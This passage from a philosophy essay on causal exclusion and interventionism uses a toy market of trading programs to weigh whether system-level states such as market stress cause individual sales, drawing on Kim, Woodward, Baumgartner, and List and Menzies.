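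Another way to treat a loop is to label each variable with a time. The channels take a little time to respond to the voltage, so the voltage now affects the conductances later, and they affect the voltage later still. As with the loop between volatility and sales, nothing in that chain causes itself. Woodward doesn't claim that this works for every loop. The method also requires data recorded often enough to show the delay. If trading programs react within a second and the records contain one figure per minute, the time labels won't separate cause from effect, and researchers would need the market's equivalent of a voltage clamp.

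However, the clamp can't change the voltage without also changing the membrane's lower-level state. The voltage depends on how charge is distributed across the membrane, so setting it means moving charge. That didn't matter for testing the channels, but it matters for Baumgartner's objection to interventionism.

### Publishing a false zero

Suppose eight of the ten programs sell at the first step in version A, where every program sells if the exchange publishes a number of six or more. The engineer intercepts the exchange's message and replaces the eight with a zero, so all ten programs hold. The true number at the next step is then zero, and the market will stay calm for good even if she stops interfering.

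If she tries this in version B, where the programs respond only to their neighbours, the false zero has no effect. When programs 1 to 8 have sold, programs 2 to 7 sell next whatever the exchange publishes. The experiment can therefore tell apart two markets that an outsider could easily confuse by looking at correlations.

The experiment shows that the published number is a cause in version A. The engineer can set it to anything from zero to ten regardless of what the programs have done, so it can be fixed independently of the pattern of sales. But she hasn't shown that the stress regime is a cause, because the market was in stress when all ten programs decided to hold. As long as she keeps the published number at zero, it makes no difference whether three programs sold or all ten did.

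On one reading of this result, the number carries the regime's influence. When nobody interferes, a change from calm to stress changes the number, which changes what the programs do. Woodward's definition allows for causes that work through intermediate steps. To test such a cause, you hold fixed the variables that are not on the path between cause and effect. The published number is on that path, so fixing it at zero blocks the regime's influence without showing that there was none.

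On a different reading, the exchange's counting routine is one more component, which receives ten inputs and sends out one number. Ten programs affect an eleventh, which then affects the ten. This is ordinary sideways causation, which Bunge said was the only kind. The programs respond to the number they receive, whether or not it matches the state of the market, so a false zero has exactly the same effect as a true one, which supports this reading.

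Further experiments on the message won't decide between the two readings. Under either one, you can say that the published number made program 1 sell, which is enough for many claims about markets and platforms. But to test a claim about stress itself, the engineer has to change how many programs sell while leaving the exchange's software alone.

The same distinction applies to a volatility-control fund, even though the fund may calculate volatility itself from market prices. An engineer could test how the fund's program responds to its input by feeding it false prices on a test machine and seeing whether it sells. To change the market's actual volatility, somebody has to trade, or get others to trade differently.

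### Baumgartner's objection

Suppose programs 1, 2 and 3 are about to sell, which would leave the market calm, and the engineer forces programs 4, 5 and 6 to sell too. The exchange publishes the number six, and all ten programs sell at the next step. Baumgartner argues in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that Woodward's original definition, from a 2003 book, doesn't permit the natural conclusion that stress caused those sales.

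According to that definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while every other variable in the set stays fixed. An indirect cause works through a chain of direct ones. An intervention on X must change X and override its usual causes. It may affect Y only through X, and it must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y whose influence bypasses X. The last two requirements rule out confounders, which are other causes that could change Y and make X look responsible.

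Applied to the toy market, Baumgartner's argument goes like this:

1. If stress causes program 1's next sale, then there is a possible intervention on stress that is independent of every cause of that sale that bypasses stress.
2. The pattern of sales is a cause of program 1's next sale.
3. The pattern is distinct from the stress, and neither causes the other, because supervenience is not a causal relation. So the pattern's influence on the next sale bypasses stress.
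4. The intervention on stress must therefore be independent of the pattern.
5. But stress can't change unless the pattern changes, so no intervention on stress is independent of the pattern.
6. Therefore stress doesn't cause program 1's next sale.

The engineer broke the rule when she forced three more programs to sell, and any other way of creating stress would break it too. Leaving the pattern out of her set of variables wouldn't help, because the requirements on an intervention cover all causes of the effect, including unlisted ones.

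Baumgartner's argument needs fewer and weaker premises than Kim's. It doesn't use the exclusion principle or any premise about overdetermination, and it requires only that the trades making up the volatility help to cause the fund's next sale, not that they be sufficient for it. So the gaps in causal closure that are a problem for Kim's argument in real markets don't weaken Baumgartner's.

It also applies outside markets. The voltage clamp moves charge, which is one cause of the channels' behavior, so the original definition would also disqualify the model experiment.

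Baumgartner doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks science should settle whether higher-level causes exist, so if a definition of causation rules them out in advance, something is wrong with the definition or with another premise. He notes that the third step fails if the higher-level state is identical to its realizer on each occasion, as in Kim's model of reduction, because there are then no longer two variables for an intervention to separate.

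Kim's reductive solution is easy to accept for a market regime. According to Baumgartner, the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober rejected it in 2007 partly because it doesn't cover conscious experience. That objection doesn't apply here, because a sales count has no conscious experience.

### What to hold fixed

Shapiro and Sober reply that holding the realizer fixed is the wrong test. To find out whether stress has any effect beyond that of the sales by programs 1 to 6, you would have to compare a market where those six sold under stress with one where the same six sold in calm. The second market is impossible, because the stress consists of those sales. They conclude that the comparison is irrelevant to whether stress is a cause. The experimenter should hold fixed any common causes of the stress and the later sales, such as a piece of news, but not the sales that make up the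 stress.

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, describes a related point that Sober had made in terms of probability. A cause should raise the probability of its effect compared with the same situation without the cause. But the probability that program 1 sells, given that programs 1 to 6 sold and the market was calm, is undefined because that condition has probability zero.

Baumgartner responds that Shapiro and Sober must be relying on a weaker definition than the one in Woodward's book. Woodward then supplied one. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistakes about what to hold fixed. As Baumgartner reconstructs the amended theory in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, an intervention on X may also change the variables that X supervenes on, which the experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed. The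 other conditions are unchanged, so the intervention must still be independent of ordinary confounders. Under this definition, the engineer's experiment counts as an intervention, and stress is a cause of the ten sales.

A simpler amendment would require independence only from the causes the experimenter has listed. Baumgartner shows that this would allow mere correlations to count as causation. Suppose an exchange raises its fees whenever bad news arrives, the higher fees reduce the number of trades, and the news separately makes investors sell. If the experimenter doesn't list the news, the fee change looks like an intervention on the number of trades, and the fall in trading looks like the cause of the selling. Woodward's exemption is narrower because it covers only variables related by supervenience or definition.

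Woodward defends the exemption with a medical example. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one of which promotes heart disease while the other protects against it. Researchers wouldn't test the effect of total cholesterol by holding both kinds fixed, because the total couldn't change. Similarly, they don't hold a drug's chemistry fixed when they test whether taking the drug cures people.

Baumgartner agrees about these cases but thinks they are easy because total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds. The researcher assumes that a single process leads to heart disease, so the two kinds can't confound a test of the total. A philosopher who believes that mental states have causal powers beyond those of the brain can't make that assumption.

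Market stress is like cholesterol here, because the number of sellers is a sum and anyone who knows which programs sold can work out the regime. So by Baumgartner's own standard, the sales that realize stress don't confound the engineer's experiment. But this defence depends on treating stress as nothing over and above the sales, so it can't also show that stress has causal powers separate from theirs.

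### Two diagrams with the same predictions

Baumgartner's main reply is that, under the amended definition, no evidence could distinguish a higher-level cause from a higher-level variable that has no effect. For example, two causal diagrams of version A could both have an arrow from the pattern of sales to the exchange's message and another from the message to the next sales, but only one might also have an arrow from stress to the message. The diagrams would predict different results only in an experiment that changed the stress without changing the pattern, and no such experiment is possible.

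The amended definition still always selects the diagram with the extra arrow. Baumgartner says that this begs the question against anyone who thinks the higher-level state has no effects. He also points out that the extra arrow goes only to the first effect outside the realizer, and that from there the influence travels through lower-level events. In version A, that first effect is the exchange's message, so even under the amended definition, any influence that stress has on program 1 goes through the published number.

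According to Baumgartner, Woodward answered in 2011 that the choice between the diagrams is ill-posed. Interventionists hold that two causal structures differ only if some manipulation could bring about different results in each. Both diagrams imply the same results for every manipulation, so they represent the same causal structure. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that intervening on a higher-level variable also changes its realizer to fit the new value. The realizer isn't a confounder, and requiring it to stay unchanged would make every higher-level variable causally inert.

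Baumgartner replies that if the extra arrow is only a convention for drawing diagrams, it doesn't support the view that higher-level states have causal powers in the world, and he seems to be right. But no exchange would choose a different policy because of the arrow, since any measure that works according to one diagram works according to the other. The intervention test can show that the market's state makes a difference to what programs do, but not that the state is a cause in addition to the trades.

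A more technical part of the dispute concerns causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with probabilities attached. Alexander Gebharter argued that the theory of these networks vindicates the exclusion argument. In *Anti-reductionist Interventionism*, Stern and Eva answer that his version of the argument depends on assumptions he doesn't justify, and they use the same kind of network to develop rules for causal inference across several levels.

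### When the regime and a program's inputs come apart

Weslake's amendment, unlike Woodward's, bans variables from appearing in the same model if they can't be set independently, so stress and the full pattern of sales never appear together. An intervention then only has to avoid confounders that can appear in the same model as the supposed cause. He reasons that if nobody could set two variables separately, neither can be a confounder for the other.

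He also points out that most of this debate assumes that the lower-level cause of the effect guarantees the higher-level state. That assumption holds in version A, because any set of sales that is enough to make program 1 sell includes at least six, which puts the market in stress.

It doesn't hold in version B. Program 5 sells if programs 4 and 6 sold, and those two sales can occur in either regime, so a more informative experiment is possible. The engineer can make programs 4 and 6 sell and switch the other eight between all holding and all selling. This moves the market from calm, with two sellers, to stress, with ten, and program 5 sells at the next step either way. If she makes programs 4 and 6 hold instead, program 5 holds next in both regimes, so stress makes no difference to program 5 when the actions of programs 4 and 6 are fixed.

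But she could get the opposite result by fixing the wrong programs. Suppose she fixes the eight programs other than 4 and 6 so that exactly four of the eight sell. The market is then in stress only if programs 4 and 6 both sell, which is also the condition for program 5 to sell next. Program 5 therefore sells whenever she creates stress and holds whenever she restores calm. Weslake describes models with this structure, in which a higher-level variable appears idle when modeled with one set of lower-level variables but appears to be a cause when modeled with another. Interventionists usually count X as a cause of Y if it is a cause in at least one model, so they can reply that the variable is a cause after all. Weslake accepts that their theory allows this reply, but he thinks the reply exposes a weakness in the theory.

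Version B supports him. Anyone who knows the programs' rules would say that program 5 was responding to its neighbours, and that the experiment with the other eight fixed was an indirect way of switching those neighbours on and off. So before testing whether a market or a ranking influences an algorithm, it helps to know what the algorithm receives. If an AI agent reads only the top ten posts on a site, an experimenter can keep those ten the same and rearrange the rest. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the rest of the ranking wasn't influencing it.

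### Production and difference-making

Kim would not be satisfied by any of these experiments, because he thinks a cause has to produce its effect. Baumgartner quotes a 2005 passage in which Kim says a mental state must somehow ride "piggyback" on physical causal chains. Kim sees no clear justification for this, because "there is only one causal process here", the one from the physical state to its physical effect. For Kim, showing that the effect depends on the mental state doesn't explain what the mental state contributed to that process.

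Kim's description is accurate for the toy market, because there is no second process in which stress pushes the programs. Someone who says the market made program 1 sell is wrong if they mean that such a push occurred.

But production is a poor guide to causes in software. Sending a six over a network takes about as much energy as sending a zero, and a computer draws the energy to place an order from its power supply. Tracing the energy therefore doesn't explain why program 1 sold when it could have held. It sold because the number was six and its rule was to sell at six or more. This explanation depends on what the program would have done if the number had been lower.

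Missing messages make the difference clearer. Suppose a program has a safety rule to sell everything if it receives nothing from the exchange for one second, and somebody cuts the cable. The program sells, and any engineer investigating the sale would blame the cut cable. But no energy or momentum travelled from the cable to the program, so someone who requires production has to deny that cutting the cable caused the sale or accept a looser kind of causation.

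A defender of Kim can allow the looser kind and still insist that causation is fundamentally production. Weslake considers several arguments that only lower-level models represent real causes. He thinks they fail, and he notes that if they succeeded, they would count against interventionism in general. The choice between the two views of causation therefore has to rest on more than market regimes. What would happen if an exchange reduced volatility is a question about difference-making, which a theory of production doesn't answer.

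### How the test goes wrong in practice

This test most often fails because the intervention also changes something else. If an exchange halts trading for fifteen minutes, prices stop moving, but the halt also directly prevents the funds from selling. A drop in their sales during the halt therefore doesn't show that smaller price swings would have led them to sell less.

Suppose an experimenter gives an agent's post on Moltbook a hundred extra upvotes, and the agent's next post is more flattering. The extra votes may have pushed the first post up the ranking, so that more agents read it and replied. The author might be responding to those replies rather than to the vote count. To test the vote count alone, the experimenter should change only the number that the author sees, and ideally choose at random which authors see a false count.

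A false number can also confound the test, because some trading programs might compare it with their own records and stop trading when the two disagree. If eight programs sold and the exchange published a zero, those programs would hold because they had detected an error. To check for this, the engineer can publish an eight after only two programs sold. Programs that follow the number will sell, and programs that detect an error will hold again.

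The timing of interventions can also mislead, because authorities tend to step in when markets are already in trouble, so their measures coincide with bad news. If funds keep selling after the authorities calm prices, the news may be the reason, so we learn little about whether volatility affects their selling.

It can even be unclear whether there is a single higher-level variable to set. Woodward doubts that his conditions are enough for downward causation, because a quantity might meet them and still be so scattered that nobody could measure or change it with higher-level methods. He would like to require a kind of coherence, as when a heat bath changes the temperature of a gas by affecting all its molecules in a coordinated way, but he admits that he can't state the requirement precisely. The engineer in the toy market has no equivalent of a heat bath, and she has to choose which programs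 to override, one at a time, to create stress.

How the engineer sets the system-level variable can affect the result. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. "Raise total cholesterol" fails this test if the effect on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. "Put the market into stress" fails it in version C because six sales and eight sales both create stress, but program 8 holds after six and sells after eight. An engineer who tried only one of them would misjudge what stress does to program 8.

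## Checking whether the regime or its exact composition makes the difference

In version C, "stress" is too broad a description of what makes program 8 sell, because the program sells only after eight or more sales. A description of a cause can also be too narrow. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. When it sees a crimson target, it pecks. The target's being crimson guaranteed the peck, because crimson is a shade of red. But saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what matters to the effect and little else.

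The engineer who forces programs 4, 5 and 6 to sell has the same problem. She could say that she put the market into stress, or that she produced a market where exactly programs 1 to 6 sold. She can't determine from this experiment alone which description identifies the cause of the next ten sales.

### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn Yablo's idea into a test. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

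1. in all the closest possible situations where F is present, G is present; and
2. in all the closest possible situations where F is absent, G is absent.

The closest situations are those most like the actual one in the respects that matter. For the pigeon, they might be situations with the same training and experimental setup. If F is actually present, the closest situations with F include some that differ slightly from what happened. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory List and Menzies adapt, counted only the actual situation as closest in that case. On his version, the first condition would hold automatically whenever F and G both occurred, so it couldn't rule anything out.

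The target's being red passes both conditions. Its being crimson fails the second, because a target that wasn't crimson would presumably have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. In another of their examples, a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg passes both conditions. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first, since 100 mg cures nobody, and taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, since 200 mg also works. Similarly, if eight programs sold in version C, Program 8 sold because at least eight did.

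On this account, something can guarantee an effect without causing it. A man who takes contraceptive pills won't get pregnant, but the pills make no difference to that. List and Menzies therefore reject Kim's exclusion principle. When a pigeon trained to peck at red targets pecks at a crimson one, the target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but its being red is still the cause.

They then consider a revised principle, on which a higher-level property and its realizer never both make a difference to the same effect. They prove that this principle is true of some systems and false of others, so nobody can settle whether it is true just by analysing the concept of causation. Suppose stress makes a difference to program 1's next sale. The exact pattern of sales also makes a difference if and only if program 1 would hold rather than sell in all the closest situations where that pattern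 is absent but the market is still in stress.

In that case, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which List and Menzies call downward exclusion. The reverse would happen if the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, because the cause would then be the crimson rather than the red.

An effect is realization-insensitive if it would be the same whichever realizer the system-level value had. List and Menzies use the term more loosely, for effects that would persist under at least some small changes of realizer. They need only this looser sense for downward exclusion, but the difference between the two senses matters in version B.

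List and Menzies's main example comes from Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' intentions to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing give the same average. List and Menzies argue that the intention caused the reach and the particular sequence didn't, because a slightly different sequence would have encoded the same intention. They acknowledge that this depends on an assumption about which alternatives are closest, whereas in the toy market we can check every alternative.

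### Eight sellers and six sellers

Suppose programs 1 to 8 sell in version A, so that all ten sell at the next step. Every stress pattern leads to ten sales and every calm pattern leads to none, so stress meets both conditions whichever alternatives we count as closest.

The exact pattern fails the second condition. Changing what one program does gives ten other patterns, eight with seven sellers and two with nine, and all ten lead to the same sales at the next step. Any other set of eight sellers would have had the same effect. So the regime made the difference, not its exact composition. No single sale made a difference either, because if program 3 had held, for example, seven programs would still have sold.

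If exactly six programs sold, the verdict on the pattern depends on which alternatives count as closest. Say programs 1 to 6 sold:

| Closest alternatives to the actual pattern | What program 1 does next | Does the exact pattern make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one program acts differently (10 patterns) | Holds after six of them, sells after four | No |
| One of the six sellers holds instead (6 patterns) | Holds after all of them | Yes |
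| One seller and one holder swap actions (24 patterns) | Sells after all of them | No |

Stress makes a difference on every row. On the second row, the exact pattern does too, so neither excludes the other. List and Menzies would call the relation between stress and the sale "realization-sensitive" here, but the label is misleading because no other stress pattern would have had a different effect. The relation meets the definition only because none of the closest alternatives is a stress pattern, so there is no case to check it against.

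List and Menzies leave the choice of alternatives to context and the conventions of each science. Economists, for instance, sometimes require a causal relation to hold even when what people know changes. For a market, the right row depends on what an investigator wants to find out. The second row is for finding out whether program 3 tipped the market into stress, and the third is for finding out whether a different six programs could have caused the same selloff.

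When considering alternatives, List and Menzies never allow inferences from an effect back to its cause. Suppose a piece of bad news made all eight programs sell. The ban rules out reasoning that without that exact pattern there would have been no bad news, and so no later sales. If such inferences were allowed, anything that shared a common cause with the later sales would seem to make a difference to them.

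### The same count with different effects

If programs 1 to 6 sell in version B, program 8 holds at the next step because its two neighbours, 7 and 9, held. If programs 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 sell instead, the count is still six, but program 8 then sells. Of the 210 possible sets of six sellers, 70 include both 7 and 9, so program 8 sells in a third of these cases.

Woodward counts a variable as a cause only if all, or almost all, realizers of a given value have the same effect, or give the effect the same probability. Otherwise an instruction to set the variable is ambiguous, because the result depends on how somebody carries it out. By this standard, neither the count of sellers nor the regime is a cause of what program 8 does.

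Program 8 sold because programs 7 and 9 both sold, which can happen in either regime. The exact pattern of trades didn't make the difference either, since program 8 would still have sold if program 1 had held while 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 sold. So when a regime fails this check, the full list of trades isn't necessarily the cause. The cause may be a fact about only two or three participants.

List and Menzies's test can miss this if we choose the alternatives badly. If only programs 7 and 9 are allowed to vary and the other eight do what they actually did, stress passes both conditions. It passes for the same reason that it seemed to move program 5 when the engineer fixed the wrong eight programs. She has to vary the composition of stress much more widely.

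### Conditional independence

Woodward's more general condition, which he calls conditional independence or conditional irrelevance, requires this wider variation. In the toy market, it applies when three things are true:

1. Some interventions on who sells change the effect.
2. Some interventions on the regime change the effect.
3. Once an intervention has set the regime, further changes to who sells that are consistent with that regime leave the effect the same.

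The test relies on the amended definition of an intervention, which lets the sales change when someone sets the regime. In version A, the engineer can set the market to stress and run through all 386 compositions, and program 1 sells every time. If she sets it to calm and runs through the other 638, program 1 never sells. *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance* (Woodward 2018) presents this as a strategy for replacing many lower-level variables with a few upper-level ones. Here, one variable with two values replaces the ten programs' actions.

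A gas is a much larger example. Describing every molecule's position and momentum would take more than 10^24 numbers, but once the temperature and volume are fixed, the remaining details have almost no effect on the pressure.

Nobody could try every arrangement of the molecules in a gas, or every month of trading that gives the same volatility. For software, we can often check what information reaches the program instead. Woodward credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with a similar point about animals. If a creature can perceive only coarse differences, only those differences affect its behaviour. A person runs from a tiger because it is a tiger, regardless of how its molecules are arranged. In version A, the exchange sends program 1 a number and no names, so the names can't matter.

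Suppose a volatility-control fund calculates volatility from daily closing prices. Given those prices, the calculation doesn't depend on who traded during the day or in what order. If the fund's target depends only on volatility, a rising month and a falling month with the same volatility lead to the same target. A fund that also follows trends might buy after the rising month and sell after the falling one, so volatility would be an ambiguous cause of its trades.

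Conditional independence is relative to a particular effect. Woodward notes that temperature and pressure explain a lot about a gas but not its specific heat, which takes quantum mechanics to explain. In version A, the regime determines whether program 9 sells next, but not whether program 9 changes what it is doing. If programs 1 to 8 sold, program 9 switches from holding to selling, and if programs 3 to 10 sold, it continues selling.

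The regime can follow a well-defined rule without determining what individual programs do. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2012) endorses List and Menzies's defence of top-down causation and asks when lower-level rules produce a well-defined rule for higher-level states. In version A they do, since stress leads to stress and calm leads to calm. In version B they don't, because nine sellers lead to eight and six lead to at most five, so stress can lead to either regime. Version C also has a well-defined rule for regimes, because the number of sellers never changes, but knowing that the market is in stress doesn't tell you whether program 8 will sell. Similarly, an analyst who found that stress reliably persists in a market still wouldn't know whether it makes any given fund sell.

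### When the independence is only approximate

Woodward describes complete irrelevance as a limiting case and suggests several ways to relax it, one of which is to require it only for most realizers, or for those most likely to occur. Suppose that a bug in version A makes program 1 hold whenever the sellers were exactly programs 5 to 10, while the other 385 stress patterns still make it sell. If we only count patterns, "stress makes program 1 sell" is a good rule with one exception. But if programs 5 to 10 run the same code and usually sell together, that exception could be the most common form of stress. The realizers therefore have to be weighted by how often they occur, which matters a great deal where many algorithms share code or a language model.

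Another test is how much of the variance explained by the lower-level variables the higher-level variable also explains. In version B, the exact pattern fully determines what program 8 does next. If all 1,024 patterns are equally likely, the regime explains just under 10% of the variance in whether program 8 sells, and the exact count explains about 14%. So version B isn't close to passing, even though stress and selling are correlated.

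Woodward also allows for cases where the details matter only briefly. If the order in which programs trade affects prices for a few seconds but not the closing price, a fund that looks only at closing prices can ignore the order.

He warns that each relaxation introduces some ambiguity. If the independence holds approximately, it is sensible to conclude that the regime is a cause under the compositions that usually occur. Anyone who makes this claim should list the known exceptions and shouldn't assume that it will still hold after the mix of programs changes. A rule that held when pension funds did most of the selling might fail when identical trading programs do most of it.

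### Does downward exclusion break causal closure?

Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) argue in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* that downward exclusion has an unacceptable consequence. If the sales by programs 1 to 8 didn't cause program 1's next sale, then that sale seems to have no cause at the component level, and causal closure is false. They consider three ways to avoid this consequence and reject all of them.

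The first option is to accept, as Menzies did, that closure fails and physical effects need not always have physical difference-making causes. Bermúdez and Cahen think no physicalist can say this, and they cite Kim's warning that physics would then have to refer to nonphysical causes, perhaps even souls. That worry has little force for a market regime, which consists only of a number of sales.

A defender could instead weaken closure to require only that every sale have a sufficient condition at the component level, even if that condition makes no difference. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that we then have to choose whether stress or the exact pattern explains the sale. If stress does, the component level no longer explains everything. If the exact pattern does, we have to give up the idea that an effect wouldn't have happened without what explains it, because program 1 would have sold without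 that exact pattern.

For the toy market, there is a way to avoid this choice. "At least six of the ten programs sold" is a statement about the components, even though it doesn't name any of them. You could write it out as a list of 386 patterns joined by "or". Butterfield, following Elliott Sober, denies that a long string of "or"s prevents a lower-level theory from explaining something. If he is right, the sale has a difference-making cause at the component level after all, and closure is safe. But that cause is just stress described at greater length. The regime then excludes the particular pattern as a cause without having any influence separate from the programs' sales, so the "causal autonomy" that List and Menzies claim for higher-level properties is quite modest here. (Kim wouldn't accept this solution, because he doesn't recognize properties like "nephrite or jadeite".)

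The third way out is to say that the exact realizer always makes a difference too. Bermúdez and Cahen object that this is hard to combine with multiple realization, and they find it bizarre that an effect could vanish when the realizer changes slightly and return when it changes more. Something similar happens when exactly six programs have sold. If one of them holds instead, the stress ends and the next sales don't occur. If the change is larger, so that two others also sell, the stress returns and the next sales do occur. However, this doesn't help when eight programs have sold, because changing any one program's action doesn't affect the outcome.

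### True causes and useful explanations

Many philosophers think that proportionality makes an explanation better but isn't required for a causal claim to be true. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of Socrates, who died because he drank hemlock. Any poison would have killed him, so on a strict reading of proportionality, the hemlock didn't cause his death. That is very hard to believe, and it is about as hard to believe that the sales by programs 1 to 8 didn't cause the selling that followed.

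Woodward holds that true causal claims can differ in how proportional they are. Replying to Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he describes proportionality as how fully a claim represents the range of dependency relations. On this view, the sales by programs 1 to 8 and the stress both caused program 1 to sell, but the claim about stress gives more information about what would have changed the outcome. He says only that we lose nothing by leaving out the trades when conditional independence holds, not that an explanation in terms of them would be worse if somebody could produce one.

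Woodward's position seems better than strict downward exclusion, because it keeps the useful part of List and Menzies's result without implying that the trades caused nothing. In version A, stress is a cause on both accounts, though they differ about the exact pattern. In version B, stress fails Woodward's condition too, so treating proportionality as a feature of good explanations doesn't make stress a cause.

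The test may also favor descriptions that are far too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that the interventionist account leads to explanations at too low a level, or at so high a level that they are virtually vacuous. The survey quotes an example from this paper in which the pigeon also pecks if somebody feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. The most proportional cause of the peck would then seem to be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation". Likewise, if program 1 also sells at closing time, "stress or closing time" would count as a better cause than stress.

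Yablo suggests weighing proportionality against how natural a property is. For the trading program, a simpler remedy is to use two variables, since an engineer can set the regime and the clock separately. From a model with both, she can work out which one to change, information that the single variable "stress or closing time" leaves out.

The opposite mistake comes from considering too few alternatives. If an analyst compares "programs 1 to 8 sold" only with "nobody sold", the exact pattern appears to make all the difference, because program 1 sells after the first and holds after the second. The survey describes a requirement that would prevent this mistake by making the variables cover all the relevant situations, but somebody still has to decide which situations are relevant. Anyone who claims that a regime, or a particular group of sellers, caused a selloff should therefore be able to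 say what they are comparing it with.

### How people judge these cases

Kim claimed that the exclusion problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, tested this on people recruited online in the United States. Participants read about "yorgis", fictional plants that give lizards a harmless artery condition called arteritis. In one version of the story, all yorgis are made of the same molecules. In the other, some are made of heavy alpha-molecules and some of pointed beta-molecules, which damage arteries in different ways. A lizard eats a particular yorgi and gets arteritis. (In the first two experiments, some participants instead read a similar story about a fictional kind of rock.)

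In the first experiment, 68 people had to choose whether the lizard got arteritis because the plant was a yorgi or because of its molecules, or answer the matching question about the rock. They clearly preferred the molecules when yorgis came in one kind, but had no significant preference when yorgis came in two. If they had reasoned as Kim does, they should have favoured the molecules more strongly with two kinds.

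The second experiment, with 322 participants, let people answer that both explanations were true, and it varied the wording of the question. The table gives the answers of those who read about two kinds of plant or rock and agreed that these things are nothing more than their particles.

| Wording of the question | Both true | Only the higher-level kind | Only the particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made the difference" | 54.8% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
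| "Caused" | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| "Physically produced" | 77.4% | 9.7% | 12.9% |

Most people accepted both causes, even when asked about physical production, the kind of causation Kim has in mind. Downward exclusion was also a minority view, although it was more common with two realizers than with one.

The third experiment, with 218 participants, separated the general condition from the specific damage. In the version with two kinds of yorgi, alpha-molecules stretched the arteries and beta-molecules made tiny holes in them, and both counted as arteritis. Among those who accepted that yorgis are only molecules, 52% to 65%, depending on the wording, said that both the plant and its molecules explained the arteritis. But when asked about the tiny holes, 64% to 71% said that only the molecules explained them.

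This fits the difference between versions A and B. Being a yorgi guarantees arteritis, just as stress guarantees a sale in version A. Being a yorgi doesn't guarantee holes, just as six sales don't guarantee that program 8 sells in version B. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people may object more to a cause that is too general to guarantee its effect than to one that is more specific than necessary.

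These judgements undermine Kim's appeal to common sense, though they can't settle what causation is. They also suggest that someone can say the market made a fund sell without denying that particular trades did. But the stories had only two realizers and explained exactly how each one worked. Blanchard and colleagues think that people might be less willing to name lower-level causes when there are many realizers and the mechanism is hard to specify, as when higher interest rates reduce inflation. Market volatility resembles the interest-rate case much more than it resembles the stories.

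## Reading system-level influence as constraint

In version B, each program sells if both its neighbours sold at the previous step. Suppose the exchange adds a rule that after any step with six or more sales, it accepts at most three sell orders at the next step, starting with the lowest-numbered program. If programs 1 to 8 sell, programs 2 to 7 send sell orders at the next step. The exchange accepts the orders from 2, 3 and 4 and rejects those from 5, 6 and 7.

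The regime now affects what the programs can do, even though their code still ignores it. After a calm step, the exchange allows any of the 1,024 patterns of sales. After a stress step, it allows only the 176 patterns with three sellers or fewer. Which of the 176 occurs depends on which programs send orders, so stress doesn't determine it.

Many defenders of downward causation think wholes usually affect their parts by constraining them, which means limiting the behaviours open to the parts without producing any one of those behaviours. This seems to avoid Kim's objection, because a constraint doesn't have to help produce an effect.

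### From machines and termites to information control

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave an early version of this view in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968). A machine's materials obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but those laws don't determine the shapes of its parts or how they fit together, which the designer chooses. Polanyi calls the design a boundary condition and finds the same relationship between levels of language. The rules for producing sounds don't determine which sounds make a word, and a vocabulary doesn't determine which words make a sentence.

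Polanyi insists that a boundary condition is "always extraneous to the process which it delimits". When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, he chose the angle, which the laws of mechanics didn't determine. Similarly, nobody could work out the limit of three sell orders from the ten programs' code.

Donald Campbell's example, as retold on the educational website Counterbalance, is the jaws of worker ants and termites, which suit their work so well that an engineer could hardly improve on them. A termite's genes carry instructions for the proteins in its jaw, but the termite has those genes and not others because natural selection kept the useful variants among many random ones. An introduction to a reprint of Campbell's *Downward causation in hierarchically organized biological systems* (1974) describes his general scheme as blind variation and selective retention, which he also applied to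 the growth of knowledge. Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* extends this form of explanation far beyond biology, so it could also apply to trading programs.

In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) try to make such cases scientifically testable. They distinguish dynamic causes, which act at their own level by exchanging quantities such as energy, from causes that only restrict what is possible. A top-down cause is of the second kind. It has causal "power" but takes effect only through dynamic causes at the lower level, so it never violates a conservation law.

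Auletta and colleagues' main evidence is a 2006 experiment on two species of bacteria whose versions of the enzyme RNase P differ in structure and chemistry. Each version could replace the other in living cells without loss of function, at least under standard growth conditions. They call a set of operations with the same outcome a functional equivalence class, and they treat such classes as strong evidence of control from above when signals steer the system towards a goal. The experimenters gave a simpler explanation, that the two versions share the features essential to the job. Interchangeability shows that some difference between the parts doesn't matter, but finding out why requires looking at the mechanism, such as the exchange's software in version A.

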